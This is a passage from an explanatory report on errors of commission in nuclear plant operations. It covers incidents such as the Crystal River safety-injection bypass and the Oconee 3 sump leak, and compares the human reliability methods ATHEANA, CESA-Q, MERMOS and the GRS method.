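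The operators decided that the reactor was cooling too fast, which would shrink the water and lower the pressure, so they raised the reactor's power several times to warm it. Reports of steam flowing to another part of the plant seemed to confirm this explanation, but stopping that flow made no difference. The pressurizer level also stayed fairly steady, which did not fit with overcooling. The operators commanded the spray valve to close, but had no flow reading for the spray line that could have exposed the fault. The briefing at the start of the shift had mentioned trouble with that valve's indicator.

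The reactor shut down automatically on low pressure at 03:09. At 03:11 an alarm warned that the pressure was nearing the point at which safety injection would start. An operator bypassed both channels of the automatic start, without consulting the procedure or asking a supervisor. He expected the crew to end the pressure drop themselves before injection was needed. He announced the bypass a minute later, and nobody objected until 03:19, when a more senior member of staff asked the supervisors whether they agreed with it. They had the bypass removed and injection started at once. (The NRC summary gives the length of the bypass as six minutes, but the times in its log make it about eight.)

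Two minutes later an operator stopped the flow again, for fear of overfilling the pressurizer. This time the crew were following a procedure, and the plant met the procedure's conditions for stopping injection. Later steps required them to isolate every possible cause of low pressure, including the spray line, but they did not continue that far. The pressure fell again. At 03:53 the same senior colleague suggested closing another valve in the spray line, and the pressure recovered quickly.

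The plant suffered no damage. The event shares several features with Three Mile Island, including an indicator that wrongly showed a valve as closed, a fear of overfilling, and a mistaken belief that persisted despite contrary evidence. In both cases, the correction came from someone outside the group that had formed the belief. At Three Mile Island, the NRC analysts gave most credit to outsiders who eventually worked out the right response. A risk analyst who assumes that a crew will soon notice its own mistake is therefore probably too optimistic, but it may be reasonable to give some credit for the arrival of someone new.

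A written check also exposed an error at North Anna 2 in Virginia in April 1993. After an automatic shutdown, an operator worried about cooling the reactor too fast disabled the entire backup feedwater system while the signal to run it was still present. His supervisors had agreed that he should "secure" the system, meaning reduce its flow, but he took the word to mean switching it off. Despite alarms, nobody noticed for about 18 minutes, until a step in the procedure for returning systems to normal revealed the mistake. Main feedwater happened to be available and refilled the steam generators.

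### Hindsight and missing counts

How to classify these actions is less certain than when they happened. At Three Mile Island, the NRC analysts classed the throttling as an error of commission caused by a mistake, which few would dispute. They called the closed feedwater valves probably an omission, because someone had failed to reopen them, though He and colleagues count equipment left misaligned after testing as a wrong action. The NRC analysts could not decide whether the misuse of the air supply was a mistake or a deliberate circumvention. They labelled the Crystal River bypass a mistake but noted that it broke the plant's procedures, so it could as easily be called a violation. The classification affects the remedy, because better indicators help people who misunderstand the plant, while stricter rules on overrides are aimed at people who knowingly break the rules.

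Hindsight makes these labels seem more certain than they are. An investigator who knows that the relief valve at Three Mile Island was open can pick out the six or seven clues that pointed to it. The crew saw those clues among many other alarms and had a plausible explanation for each. The 1986 Chernobyl investigators also misjudged the rules, because they accepted oral statements about what the plant prohibited and did not know about the fault in the control rods. Several actions described as violations turned out not to be when someone checked the operating documents.

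One way to limit the problem is to describe the situation a crew faced before judging what they did. In *An Analysis of Recent Operational Events Involving Errors of Commission*, Podofillini and Dang of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland compared this approach with a typical root cause analysis. They used CESA-Q, the part of a Swiss method that estimates the probability of inappropriate decisions. Analysts had built its set of contributing factors from 26 operating events, mostly from the 1990s, and Podofillini and Dang applied it to three more recent ones. They found that the two approaches differ fundamentally in aim, since CESA-Q characterises the situation in which operators decide, while root cause analysis looks for the causes of the failures.

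Crystal River shows why the difference matters. A root cause analyst would probably list the broken actuator, the weak supervision and the lack of a procedure for diagnosing falling pressure, all of which the plant could fix. Someone trying to predict the next such event needs to know that at 03:11 the operator faced falling pressure with no known cause and an alarm indicating that he could block the automatic start, and had only a few minutes to choose. A different fault at another plant could leave its crew with the same choice. Three events are too few to show that CESA-Q identifies such situations reliably, and its developers chose the comparison themselves.

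Neither approach yields a probability, because event reports include the errors but omit most of the opportunities for error. If the 14 bypasses came from 100 situations in which a crew was tempted to bypass a system, the error probability would be 0.14. If they came from 10,000, it would be 0.0014. Nobody counted the crews who were tempted but left the system alone. Counting every time a crew stopped safety injection wouldn't help much either, because procedures often require it and most of those stops are presumably correct.

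Analysts also study only a selection of cases in depth. Between 1990 and 1992, NRC staff closely examined 17 events, which they estimated were a quarter to a third of all those that had seriously challenged operating crews. That leaves about 34 to 51 that they did not examine in the same way, plus an unknown number that crews handled so well that they were never counted as challenges. Barriere and colleagues' claim that human performance is a dominant source of risk is therefore plausible but hard to establish from a list of accidents.

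Counts of errors are more useful when they cover a narrowly defined situation. Two crews are known to have faced a stuck-open relief valve, a rising pressurizer level and running injection pumps, and both cut the injection. Two cases can't establish a probability, and there may be others that drew no attention, but they suggest that the error was likely in this situation, with a probability far above the 1 in 1,000 or so that an analyst might assign to stopping a pump by accident. Such a combination of plant conditions and human factors is called an error-forcing context in ATHEANA, a method that depends on finding these combinations before they cause an accident.

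## How does ATHEANA look for situations in which a wrong action seems right?

The NRC sponsored ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) during the 1990s because its existing methods could not credibly handle errors like those at Three Mile Island. Earlier analysts had in effect asked how likely a random operator error was under nominal conditions, the standard version of an accident that a PRA assumes. The NRC team instead asked how likely the plant was to get into a situation where an error was very likely.

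ATHEANA shifts much of the analysis from the operators to the plant. A THERP analyst starts from an error rate for a task, while an ATHEANA analyst looks for the faulty gauges, odd leaks and unusual timings that could mislead a crew, and estimates how often they occur together. If the situation is misleading enough, most crews would make the error, so the uncertain estimate of how crews will act matters less.

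The NRC team also had a statistical argument for the change. An average error rate is correct only if its data include easy and misleading situations in the same proportions as the plant will meet them, and nuclear operating experience is too short to provide such data. Analysts had made the problem worse by excluding Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, on the grounds that the industry had fixed their causes, which removed the most misleading situations from the data. Estimating the frequency of rare situations directly runs into the same shortage of records. But plants do record how often particular valves and gauges fail, so an analyst can calculate the frequency of a rare combination from those of its parts, provided the parts fail independently.

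### Why operators explain away the evidence

ATHEANA's psychology centres on the situation model, an operator's current understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators use it to decide which instruments to look at and what readings to expect. When a reading is odd, they tend to check whether their understanding already explains it, whether the instrument might be faulty, and whether the reading is normal for the plant's present state. If the answer to any of these is yes, they usually stop looking. The Three Mile Island crew attributed the hot pipe below the relief valve to the valve's known leak.

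The NRC team uses the term "error mechanisms" for mental habits that can lead people to take wrong actions, although these habits are usually useful. An operator who recognises a familiar pattern can respond quickly without working everything out from first principles. This causes trouble when the accident looks like a familiar one but differs in an important way. People also tend to look for evidence that supports their first explanation, so they may never check a gauge that would contradict it.

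The human side of an error-forcing context consists of performance-shaping factors, such as training, procedures, stress and the layout of the control room. Analysts have to consider these together with the plant conditions, because a panel that works well in the expected accident may hide the one indicator that matters in a slightly different one.

### The ten steps

A team does the analysis. The NRC recommends that a human reliability analyst lead the team and that the other members be a PRA analyst, a senior reactor operator, a trainer who runs simulator exercises, and a specialist in how heat and water behave in the plant. The table lists the steps of the analysis and the result of each.

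| Step | What the team has at the end |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the issue | A question to answer, such as whether anything could mislead operators into stopping safety injection too early |
| 2. Set the scope | A list of the initiating events and accident sequences to study |
| 3. Describe the expected scenario | A timeline of plant readings, equipment responses and operator actions |
| 4. Define failure events and unsafe actions | A list of the actions that could cause the unwanted outcome |
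| 5. Find weak points in knowledge and rules | Notes on expectations, habits and procedure steps that could mislead the crew |
| 6. Search for deviations | Descriptions of accidents that depart from the expected one, with the wrong actions they invite |
| 7. Add complicating factors | Fuller contexts, including faulty equipment and instruments |
| 8. Judge recovery | Completed contexts that cover why the crew might not correct the action |
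| 9. Resolve the issue | An answer in words or a probability |
| 10. Add the result to the PRA | Revised event trees or fault trees |

Some analyses stop before quantification. If the question is only whether something could mislead the crew, it is enough to describe the conditions that would do so. One plant in an early trial added a scenario to its operator training without calculating any change in risk.

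The team describes the expected scenario in step 3 because it spends the later steps looking for departures from it. In a typical small leak, the pressure and the pressurizer level fall, safety injection starts, and the crew works through the emergency procedure. Where possible, the team bases the description on what nearly all the plant's operators expect to happen and checks it against engineering calculations.

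Step 4 of ATHEANA shortens the endless list of possible wrong actions that discouraged Swain and Guttmann. The team starts from the functions that the plant needs in the accident and asks how people could take them away, instead of going through every switch in the control room. The NRC gives four main ways: turning off running equipment, bypassing an automatic start signal, changing the plant's configuration so that protective interlocks no longer work, and using up or diverting a resource such as stored water. For a small leak, this quickly produces a short list that includes stopping the injection pumps, throttling their flow and blocking their automatic start.

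In step 5, the team looks for reasons operators might take these wrong actions. It notes which accidents the crews have practised often or heard about recently, because people recall those first. It also notes informal rules, such as a distrust of a certain gauge. The team then goes through the emergency procedures and marks ambiguous instructions and any step that could lead the crew to turn off a needed function, such as one that tells operators when to stop safety injection.

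The search for deviations in step 6 is the core of the method, and the NRC divides it into four overlapping searches:

- **Physical differences.** The team takes the expected accident and applies words such as "larger", "smaller", "faster" and "slower". A leak might grow, for example, or open in an unusual place.
- **Rules.** The team goes to the decision points in the procedures and asks what differences in the accident would make a crew take the wrong branch.
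- **Support systems.** The team looks for faults in shared supplies, such as compressed air, that would make several pieces of equipment misbehave at once. To the crew these may look like unrelated failures.
- **Working backwards.** The team starts from a catalogue of error types and operator habits, picks those that would lead to the unsafe action, and looks for plant conditions that could trigger them.

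One deviation in the NRC team's small-leak example is an opening in the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, as at Three Mile Island. An analyst who treats all small leaks alike would miss it, because it affects the equipment like any other small leak. PRA analysts usually assume the version of an accident that demands the most from the pumps, which may not be the hardest to understand.

In step 7 the team adds instrument faults, equipment already out of service and anything else that would make the deviation more confusing. The NRC provides tables for this that start from how a reading behaves. A small change in an important reading may not seem urgent, while a very large one may lead the crew to disbelieve it and blame the sensor. The tables then list the wrong actions that could follow and the features of training or control panels that would make those actions more likely. The tables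 make the search less dependent on the analysts remembering the right accident, but they can't guarantee that the team will find every dangerous context.

### Why several alarms may not be enough

Step 8 deals with recovery from errors. Analysts have often treated each alarm after an error as an independent chance to catch it. The NRC team used an event at Oconee 3 in South Carolina to show how wrong this assumption can be.

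On 8 March 1991 the reactor was shut down for refuelling, and staff were about to test a valve on a pipe that leads to the emergency sump, a collecting pit in the containment building. A technician had put the metal plate meant to seal this pipe on the wrong pipe, and an operator sent to check the plate had reported that it was in the right place. When the valve opened during the test, water from the reactor ran into the sump.

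| Sign of the leak | The crew's response |
|---|---|
| High-level alarm in the emergency sump | None, because this small sump often fills with minor leakage |
| Reactor water level low and falling | They suspected the level gauge |
| High-level alarm in the normal sump | They suspected that someone was washing down the area |
| Low-level alarm from a separate ultrasonic instrument | They began to investigate and opened the procedure for loss of cooling |
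| Technicians in the building confirmed the falling level and reported rising radiation | None |
| The current to a cooling pump fluctuated | They stopped the pump and let in water from a storage tank |
| The reactor's level did not recover | They shut off the tank and sent someone to close the sump valve |

The NRC team calculated the probability an analyst would get by treating these signs as independent. They assumed the fuel would already be damaged by the sixth sign, which left five chances to stop the leak. They gave a probability of 0.1 to missing the first, 0.003 to the second and 0.1 to each of the other three. The product is 3 × 10⁻⁷, yet the real crew didn't stop the leak at any of the five. The crew took about 23 minutes to find it, and about 14,000 gallons drained away, including some 4,300 that they had let in from the storage tank.

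The signs weren't independent because the crew judged all of them on the belief that the plate had sealed the pipe. Given that belief, a falling level seemed more likely to be a bad gauge than a leak. The NRC team chose the event because it was striking, so the event can't show how often crews miss five signs in a row. It does show that multiplying small probabilities can produce a very reassuring figure that has little to do with how people reason.

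### The formula and a small leak

For one unsafe action, ATHEANA's quantification has three parts: the probability of the context, the probability of the action in that context, and the probability that nobody corrects it in time. Adding the results for all the contexts gives

P(F | S) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | S) × P(A | Cᵢ, S) × P(N | A, Cᵢ, S)

- S is the accident scenario, such as a small leak with safety injection running.
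- Cᵢ is one particular context, with the number i to tell it from the others. The contexts must not overlap, or the sum would count some accidents twice.
- A is the unsafe action, such as stopping the injection pumps.
- N means that nobody corrects the action before the harm occurs, which is usually core damage.
- F is the resulting human failure event.
- P( ) means the probability of whatever is in the brackets, the upright bar means "given", and Σᵢ means that the analyst adds up the products for all the contexts.

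If several unsafe actions could cause the same failure, the analyst works out the sum for each and adds those too.

Analysts should estimate the probability of a context from plant records if possible, otherwise from engineering calculations, and from expert judgement only as a last resort. For the probability of the action itself, the NRC distinguishes three situations. At one extreme, the context is so compelling that the action is virtually certain, and the analyst uses 0.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 1.0. This estimate is oddly at the bottom of its own range, but it is too low by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how often the context occurs. At the other extreme, the context hardly misleads anyone, and the analyst uses an older method.

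Most contexts lie in between. For these, the best evidence comes from the plant's trainers, who may have seen what fraction of crews take the action in a similar simulator exercise. If the trainers have no such evidence, analysts can use a method such as HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which gives a failure probability of 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, and 0.02 for a routine, well-practised one.

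The analysts can also judge how likely the action is from the error mechanism involved. The NRC team considers fixation and confirmation bias very likely to lead to an unsafe action, based on the number and severity of past events, and gives reluctance a low likelihood. Dougherty, however, had thought reluctance a more likely cause than misdiagnosis when a crew fails to use feed and bleed. Two careful analyses of the same crew could therefore produce quite different estimates.

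The table applies the formula to a small leak, using invented numbers. The first row covers the ordinary accident, and in the other two a relief valve is stuck open at the top of the pressurizer.

| Context | Share of small leaks | Crew wrongly stops injection | Crew does not restart it in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from a pipe, instruments working | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00975 |
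| Relief valve stuck open, panel correctly shows it open | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| Relief valve stuck open, panel wrongly shows it closed | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00125 |

In the ordinary leak, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With the valve stuck open, it is 0.03 if the panel is correct and 0.25 if the panel is misleading. Failure is 25 times as likely in the last context as in the first because the false indication makes the crew likely to stop the injection and then to leave it off, as they see no reason to restart it.

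However, the total is about 0.012, and the ordinary leak accounts for more than four-fifths of it because 0.1 is a very cautious value for a well-practised accident with working instruments. If the crew wrongly stopped injection in only 1 ordinary leak out of 1,000, the total would fall to about 0.002, and 95% of it would come from the two stuck-valve contexts. So the probability of error in the ordinary accident, which gets the least attention in ATHEANA, largely determines whether the misleading contexts dominate the risk.

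### The feedwater example and Reer's objection

An objection by the reliability analyst Bernhard Reer centres on this weakness. It concerns ATHEANA's worked example of a loss of main feedwater, in which the crew worsens the remaining cooling through the steam generators. The context had a probability of 10⁻⁷, and the wrong action had a probability of 0.5 in that context, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ before any allowance for recovery.

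Reer pointed out that this treats the error as negligible in the other 99.99999% of contexts, although in real events crews degraded the cooling while their gauges were working. If crews in those other contexts took the wrong action once in a million times, they would add 10⁻⁶ to the total, twenty times the calculated figure. At a rate of 0.0001, the bottom of the range that the NRC's own good-practice guidance gives for most errors after an initiating event, they would add 2,000 times the calculated figure.

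The errors at American plants also suggest that a wrong action can seem right in an ordinary context. At North Anna, a misunderstood word was enough to cause an error, and an analyst looking for rare combinations of faults would probably not have considered it.

The 2000 manual tells analysts to use an older method when the context is weak, but the NRC team also expected them to drop most weak contexts during the search, before the calculation. An analyst who followed that advice would get a sum with only the strongest contexts in it. This weakens the possible defence that 5 × 10⁻⁸ is the contribution of one context and not the whole sum.

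A related problem arises in step 7, when analysts add factors to a context. Each added factor makes the context rarer and the error in it more likely. Strictly, the product of the context's frequency and the error's probability can't rise, although the NRC team wrote that it could go up or down. Leaks with a stuck valve and a tired crew are a subset of leaks with a stuck valve, so the errors in the first group can't outnumber those in the second. If the estimated product rises when the analyst adds tiredness, the earlier estimate for the stuck valve was too low. If it falls, the analyst has left out all the errors that alert crews make. A team that keeps adding factors until the error seems inevitable will end up with a convincing scenario that has almost no chance of occurring.

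The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide*, published in 2007, partly answers the objection. In 2000 an error-forcing context was one that made error very likely, but the guide requires only that it make unsafe actions more likely, so the definition now includes many less extreme situations. Analysts first assess the good and bad influences on the crew in the nominal accident, then search for plausible deviations from it. The guide also covers how to combine several contexts for the same action.

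The guide also introduces a structured expert elicitation for estimating the probabilities. The analysts bring the experts together, in one room if possible, and explain the context and the action in detail. The experts share and discuss their evidence, and each gives a probability with a range of uncertainty. The group then agrees on a consensus value, and the analysts check whether the results make sense compared with one another. The NRC team separates variation from one event to the next, such as whether the crew on duty is tired, from lack of knowledge about how crews behave.

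This is a considerable improvement, mainly because experts who must also consider the ordinary accident are less likely to assign no error to it. It doesn't supply the missing data. Trainers know how their crews behave in the simulator but have seen few real accidents, and an expert who hasn't thought of a misunderstood word won't include it. The NRC staff had acknowledged in 2000 that the repeatability of the method's results needed work, and it isn't obvious that group discussion would lead two teams to the same number.

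### Rule-breaking by people who mean well

ATHEANA's word for a violation is "circumvention". It is one of the labels for unsafe actions in analyses of past events, and the NRC analysts considered it for the misused air supply at Three Mile Island.

In a forward-looking analysis, circumventions mostly enter as part of the context. The NRC team warns that plants that routinely let staff bypass interlocks and safety systems make unsafe actions significantly more likely when something unfamiliar happens. One of its examples is the LaSalle 2 plant in Illinois, where a system for cleaning the reactor's water had repeatedly shut itself off needlessly, and management had issued a directive about these false alarms. In April 1992, that history led staff to wrongly bypass an automatic shut-off. Given the directive, it is hard to say whether this was a violation, but an analyst doesn't need to settle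 that to see that the next crew might do the same.

HEART handles a similar influence with a multiplier, raising the probability of failure by a factor of up to 9 when there is an easily accessible way to override information or controls. This makes some sense for a tempting bypass switch, but the factor doesn't depend on whether the operator misjudges the situation or knowingly breaks a rule.

ATHEANA assumes that operators mean well. The NRC team thought that very few operators who took an unsafe action could reasonably be blamed, and that the situation had nearly always led them into it. The team therefore described the typical operator as doing what seemed correct at the time. This is a sensible starting point for a crew that misreads a water level, but it fits less well with someone who understands the plant, knows the rule and breaks it because the job would otherwise take all night.

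The developers knew about such motives and describe operators weighing safety against lost production and underestimating unlikely dangers when they feel in control. But the searches mostly start from the plant's physical behaviour, its procedures and its support systems, and the accompanying tables sort mistakes largely by how the instruments behave. An analyst at Chernobyl could have entered the pressure to finish the turbine test as a performance-shaping factor, but would have had little help from the method in thinking of it.

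The assumption does not hold for a saboteur, who can create the misleading context by disabling a gauge. An analyst can't estimate the probability of that context from the rate at which gauges fail by themselves.

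## How do European methods find and quantify errors of commission?

While the NRC was developing ATHEANA, European researchers were also working on errors of commission. Most worked for electricity companies or national research institutes, and their methods are mostly simpler than ATHEANA. Like the NRC, they had to choose which of the countless possible wrong actions to study, and to estimate a probability for each when nobody had counted the opportunities for it.

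### Actions that nobody needed

In 1993 four organisations formed an informal working group called EARTH (European Association on Reliability Techniques for Humans): the French nuclear operator Électricité de France (EDF), the German reactor safety organisation GRS, the Dutch company KEMA and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. *Human-centered modeling in human reliability analysis* (Mosneron-Dupin, Reer and colleagues, 1997) describes the group's first results, which include nine cases from operating plants. In eight of them someone probably acted on purpose.

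The group's term for such an act is "decision-based unrequired action", an intended action that the plant did not need and that made its condition worse. They avoided "error of commission" partly because it fits event trees badly. If an operator starts pump A instead of pump B, then B is still off and A is running when it shouldn't be, and an analyst has to model these two effects separately. Besides the injection cut at Three Mile Island, the cases include:

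- **Browns Ferry, 1975.** Workers used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set the cables on fire.
- **Brunsbüttel, Germany, 1978.** Steam was leaking into the turbine hall. Staff blocked the automatic shutdown so that they could inspect the hall and find the leak.
- **Davis-Besse, 1985.** The main feedwater pumps failed, and an operator tried to start the auxiliary pumps by hand although they would have started automatically. The attempt cut off the steam generators, and both auxiliary pumps failed.
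- **Biblis A, Germany, 1987.** A valve had stuck open. Staff opened a test pipe, hoping that the flow would push the valve shut, and for a short time the reactor lost coolant outside the containment building.

Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues argue that the older methods do not account for people's purposes, because an analyst starts from a prescribed task and judges how well the signals in the control room will prompt it. They suggest that "task reliability analysis" would be a better name for the practice. In a study of a research reactor, for example, analysts assumed that after a leak the staff would first prepare a backup water supply. When asked, the operators said their priorities were switching off the alarm horn and rescuing people from the reactor hall.

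The group therefore looked for "cognitive tendencies", habits of thought that an analyst could use to predict such decisions. The Browns Ferry workers had used a candle to find a leak, sealed it, and then started the fire when they repeated the check. The group suggests that people become less careful after an apparent success. A related idea from Jülich is to compare the failure that worries the analyst with the failure that worries the operator. At Three Mile Island, an analyst would worry about losing coolant, but the crew worried about overfilling the pressurizer.

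Nine hand-picked cases can't show how common such decisions are. The claim that these decisions matter for risk rests on how serious some of the cases were, which is a fair but limited argument. The group also offered no method and called for more detailed guidelines.

### Starting from the actions that procedures require

The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland developed CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment) in the late 1990s. Bernhard Reer, who had worked at Jülich and taken part in EARTH, led the work. CESA is based on the idea that an action crews have to take in some accidents may wrongly seem to be required in others.

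An ATHEANA team starts from an accident, works out which functions the plant needs, and looks for actions that would remove them. A CESA analyst goes the other way, from an action to the systems it affects and then to the accidents in which it would be wrong. He and colleagues list four steps, which would apply to safety injection as follows:

1. **Catalogue the actions that the procedures require.** Stopping the injection pumps is in the catalogue because crews have to do it once the reactor has enough water.
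2. **Link them to important systems.** Stopping the pumps stays in the analysis because a reactor that is losing coolant depends on them.
3. **Find specific accidents in which the action would be wrong but could seem right.** A leak through the top of the pressurizer is one, as at Three Mile Island.
4. **Describe these situations in detail and estimate their probabilities.**

The search is finite because a plant's emergency procedures name a limited number of actions. A catalogue of these actions also tends to yield plausible errors, because crews have practised the actions and know reasons for taking them.

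CESA shows the analyst only part of the problem, as Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004) acknowledge in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*. The EARTH cases give some idea of which part. Stopping injection and starting auxiliary feedwater are both standard actions, so a CESA analyst could have identified the errors at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. Using the test pipe at Biblis was an improvisation, and probably neither that nor blocking the shutdown at Brunsbüttel would have been in any catalogue. ATHEANA might do better on Brunsbüttel, because its list of ways to lose a function includes bypassed automatic signals. An analyst with enough time would do well to search in both directions.

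EDF Energy, EDF's British company, has proposed searching for errors of commission at decision points. He and colleagues describe a method in which analysts break a task into steps as usual and mark each point where the operator has to decide something. They assume that complex errors of commission can occur only at these points, and that existing methods already find simpler wrong actions, such as turning the wrong switch. They think the main gap is that nobody works out how those simpler actions then affect the plant. They adapt existing methods to assess the errors, so the probabilities come from the same sources as before.

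Dougherty made a similar argument in 1993, and it has the same weakness. The operator at Crystal River responded to an alarm by bypassing safety injection without opening the procedure. An analyst would find that error only by treating the alarm as a decision point, even though no written step had led the operator to it.

### CESA-Q: rating a situation against past events

Dang and Reer (2002), in *Decision and commission errors*, considered the early results on finding errors promising, but thought that without good probabilities analysts could only partly estimate how much the errors added to the risk. In the first CESA trial, the analysts used error probabilities from THERP. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, a two-part article in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, doubts that such figures apply to crews' decisions. For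 example, THERP's values for reading a display correctly may be a poor guide to whether a crew will draw the right conclusion from it. Reer's review is informed but not neutral, since CESA is his own method.

PSI developed a separate method, CESA-Q, to estimate the probabilities of errors of commission. *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2014) describes how it works. The analyst first decides which of four situations could lead the crew to the wrong action.

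| Situation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading indication or instruction | A display or procedure suggests that a wrong action is acceptable or necessary | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Adverse exception | The crew follows a suitable strategy, but something unusual makes one of its actions wrong | The leak into the sump at Oconee 3, 1991 |
| Adverse distraction | Something draws the operator's attention towards a wrong action | Damage to injection pumps at Oconee 3, 1997 |
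| Risky incentive | Breaking a precautionary rule would bring a notable benefit | Staff bypass a protection to avoid a costly delay (invented) |

The analyst then rates eight factors that make the error more or less likely. Four concern checking: whether there are hints that the action is wrong, whether the crew has the means to check, and how difficult and laborious the check would be. The others are time pressure, the benefit the crew expects, the damage they might fear, and whether a colleague is likely to step in. The ratings lead to an index *i*, which runs from 0 for a situation that practically forces the error to 5 for one that does not encourage it at all. The probability of the error is

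P = e^(−1.315 × i)

so each step up the scale divides the probability by about 3.7.

| Index *i* | Pressure towards the error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extremely high | 1 |
| 1 | Very high | 0.27 |
| 2 | High | 0.072 |
| 3 | Low | 0.019 |
| 4 | Very low | 0.0052 |
| 5 | None | 0.0014 |

The lowest value is not zero, so an ordinary situation still adds to the total. This avoids the fault Reer found in ATHEANA's feedwater example.

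The developers gave Three Mile Island an index of 1, which means about one crew in four would have cut the injection. If that is right, the chance that both the crew there and the earlier crew at Davis-Besse would do so is about 0.27 × 0.27, or 7%. The rating may therefore be too low, though two well-known cases are weak evidence against it.

The probabilities in CESA-Q come partly from operating experience and partly from judgement. All 26 events in its database include errors, so analysts can't calculate an error rate from them. The constant 1.315 comes from Reer's separate statistical analysis of operating events, while experts judged the index for each event. In the original version of CESA-Q, an analyst looked for the most similar event, took its probability and adjusted it. Close matches were rare with only 26 events, and analysts had little guidance on how far to adjust the probability.

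Podofillini and colleagues tried to reduce this reliance on judgement with a Bayesian belief net, a diagram in which conditional probabilities link causes to effects. The user rates the eight factors, and the net converts the ratings into an error probability. Connecting all eight factors directly to the result would have required 1,296 probability distributions, so they first combined some factors into groups. This left 94 distributions, which they generated from a few mathematical functions. They then adjusted the weights by trial and error until the net roughly reproduced the database.

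The net works reasonably well for events in the middle of the scale, but it underestimates the pressure in the most compelling situations, which analysts most need to identify. Podofillini and colleagues point out that users could correct those values by hand, but this would bring back the judgement the net was meant to remove. They built and checked the net with the same 26 events, so the check can't show how it would perform on new ones. Podofillini, Reer and Dang (2021), in *Analysis of recent operational events involving inappropriate actions*, have since applied the factors to events from 2000 to 2016 and traced most of the wrong decisions to procedures, control room interfaces, experience and training. This suggests that the factors still fit, but it can't test the probabilities because the errors had already happened.

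### MERMOS: how a sensible crew fails

EDF's method is MERMOS, a French acronym that means roughly "method for evaluating the completion of operators' safety missions". *The CICA concept for use in the MERMOS method* (Le Bot, Pesme and Meyer, 2007) describes it as the company's reference method and traces its design to simulator observations and to accidents such as Three Mile Island. EDF first developed it for its N4 reactors, according to *Modeling analyses and data in human reliability* (Arnaud, 2010), a thesis written at the company. EDF's older method, derived from THERP, no longer suited control rooms that display procedures automatically.

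MERMOS analysts study the whole crew, together with its procedures and displays, rather than one operator. They assume that colleagues and other defences would correct an individual's error, so an accident requires the crew as a whole to take an unsuitable course and stay on it. The analysis has four main elements:

- **Mission.** This is what the crew must achieve after the initiating event, usually within a set time. One example is not to stop the injection pumps for more than an hour during a leak through a stuck-open relief valve.
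- **Failure scenario.** This is one way for the mission to fail. Analysts look for failures of strategy, action and diagnosis, such as a wrong strategy, no action, or a false picture of the plant's condition.
- **Crew characteristics.** EDF calls these CICAs, from the French for "important characteristics of emergency operation". They describe how the crew is working and what it is trying to do, for example going through the procedure step by step.
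- **Situation features.** These are the circumstances that explain why the crew is working in that way, such as a false reading of the water level.

In MERMOS, analysts work backwards from the failure to the crew characteristics that could produce it, and then to the situation. These characteristics are not errors in themselves. For example, following a procedure step by step is normally good practice, and it leads to failure only when the procedure doesn't fit the accident. MERMOS therefore suits the EARTH cases, in which people had reasonable aims.

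The probability that the mission fails is approximately

P(F) ≈ pᵣ + (p₁₁ × p₁₂ × …) + (p₂₁ × p₂₂ × …) + …

Each bracket is one failure path. For example, p₁₂ is the probability of the second element in the first path. The residual probability pᵣ covers failures that the analysts could not imagine, and EDF sets it between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Reer reproduces a path from an EDF publication for the mission of keeping the injection pumps running. The published example gives no probabilities, so the numbers in the table are invented.

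| Element of the path | Type | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| The crew thinks the reactor has enough water | Situation | 0.1 |
| The pressure in the containment building rises sharply | Situation | 0.3 |
| The safety engineer is absent or goes along with the crew | Situation | 0.3 |
| The supervisor goes along with the crew | Situation | 0.5 |
| The crew is already thinking about a later objective | Crew characteristic | 0.3 |
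| The crew concentrates on the containment building | Crew characteristic | 0.3 |
| The crew stops the pumps to reduce the leak and keeps them off for over an hour | Failure scenario | 0.1 |

The product is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Adding a residual of 10⁻⁴ brings the total to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than two-thirds of which comes from failures that nobody has described. Other paths would add to the total, such as one in which an operator accidentally stops the pumps and a false level reading hides the mistake.

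Small differences in judgment have a large effect when many probabilities are multiplied. An analyst who judged each of the seven elements to be twice as likely would get a path probability of about 0.005, 128 times higher. The probabilities of the elements also have to be conditional on one another. A supervisor who sees the same displays as the crew is likely to share its belief, and so should be judged much more likely to go along than an independent checker. Ignoring this would repeat the mistake that the NRC team illustrated with the leak at Oconee.

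Analysts choose nearly all the figures by judgement, using values between 0.01 and 1. The residual is also a judgement, and EDF took its range from values in its earlier method. Reer considers the range reasonable because other analysts have suggested similar lower limits. He is more critical of the rest, noting that he found no fully documented example of a MERMOS analysis and that an element such as "the crew thinks the reactor has enough water" may deserve its own analysis. That belief was the main thing to explain at Three Mile Island. Arnaud's thesis aimed to improve consistency by classifying EDF's past analyses so that users could find and start from similar scenarios.

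### GRS and CREAM: scales instead of direct estimates

The German method from GRS provides a checklist of habits of thought, much as EARTH had recommended. It has 24 cognitive factors in five groups:

- six on how people form goals, such as overestimating the chance that an action will succeed
- seven on learning and experience, such as recalling familiar problems faster than unfamiliar ones
- five on coping with stress, such as looking for a quick fix to one part of the problem
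- five on combining information, such as neglecting a reading that has not changed for a long time
- one on the limits of how much information people can process.

The high temperature reading from the pipe below the relief valve at Three Mile Island would fit the fourth group, since the crew was used to it. The analyst also considers ergonomic factors, such as whether displays are easy to read, and then chooses one of five load levels.

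| Load level | Conditions | Probability of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing likely to harm decision-making | 0 |
| 2 | Mostly favourable, recovery possible | 0.01 |
| 3 | Partly adverse, recovery possible | 0.1 |
| 4 | Mainly adverse, recovery possible | 0.5 |
| 5 | Mainly adverse, recovery impossible | 1 |

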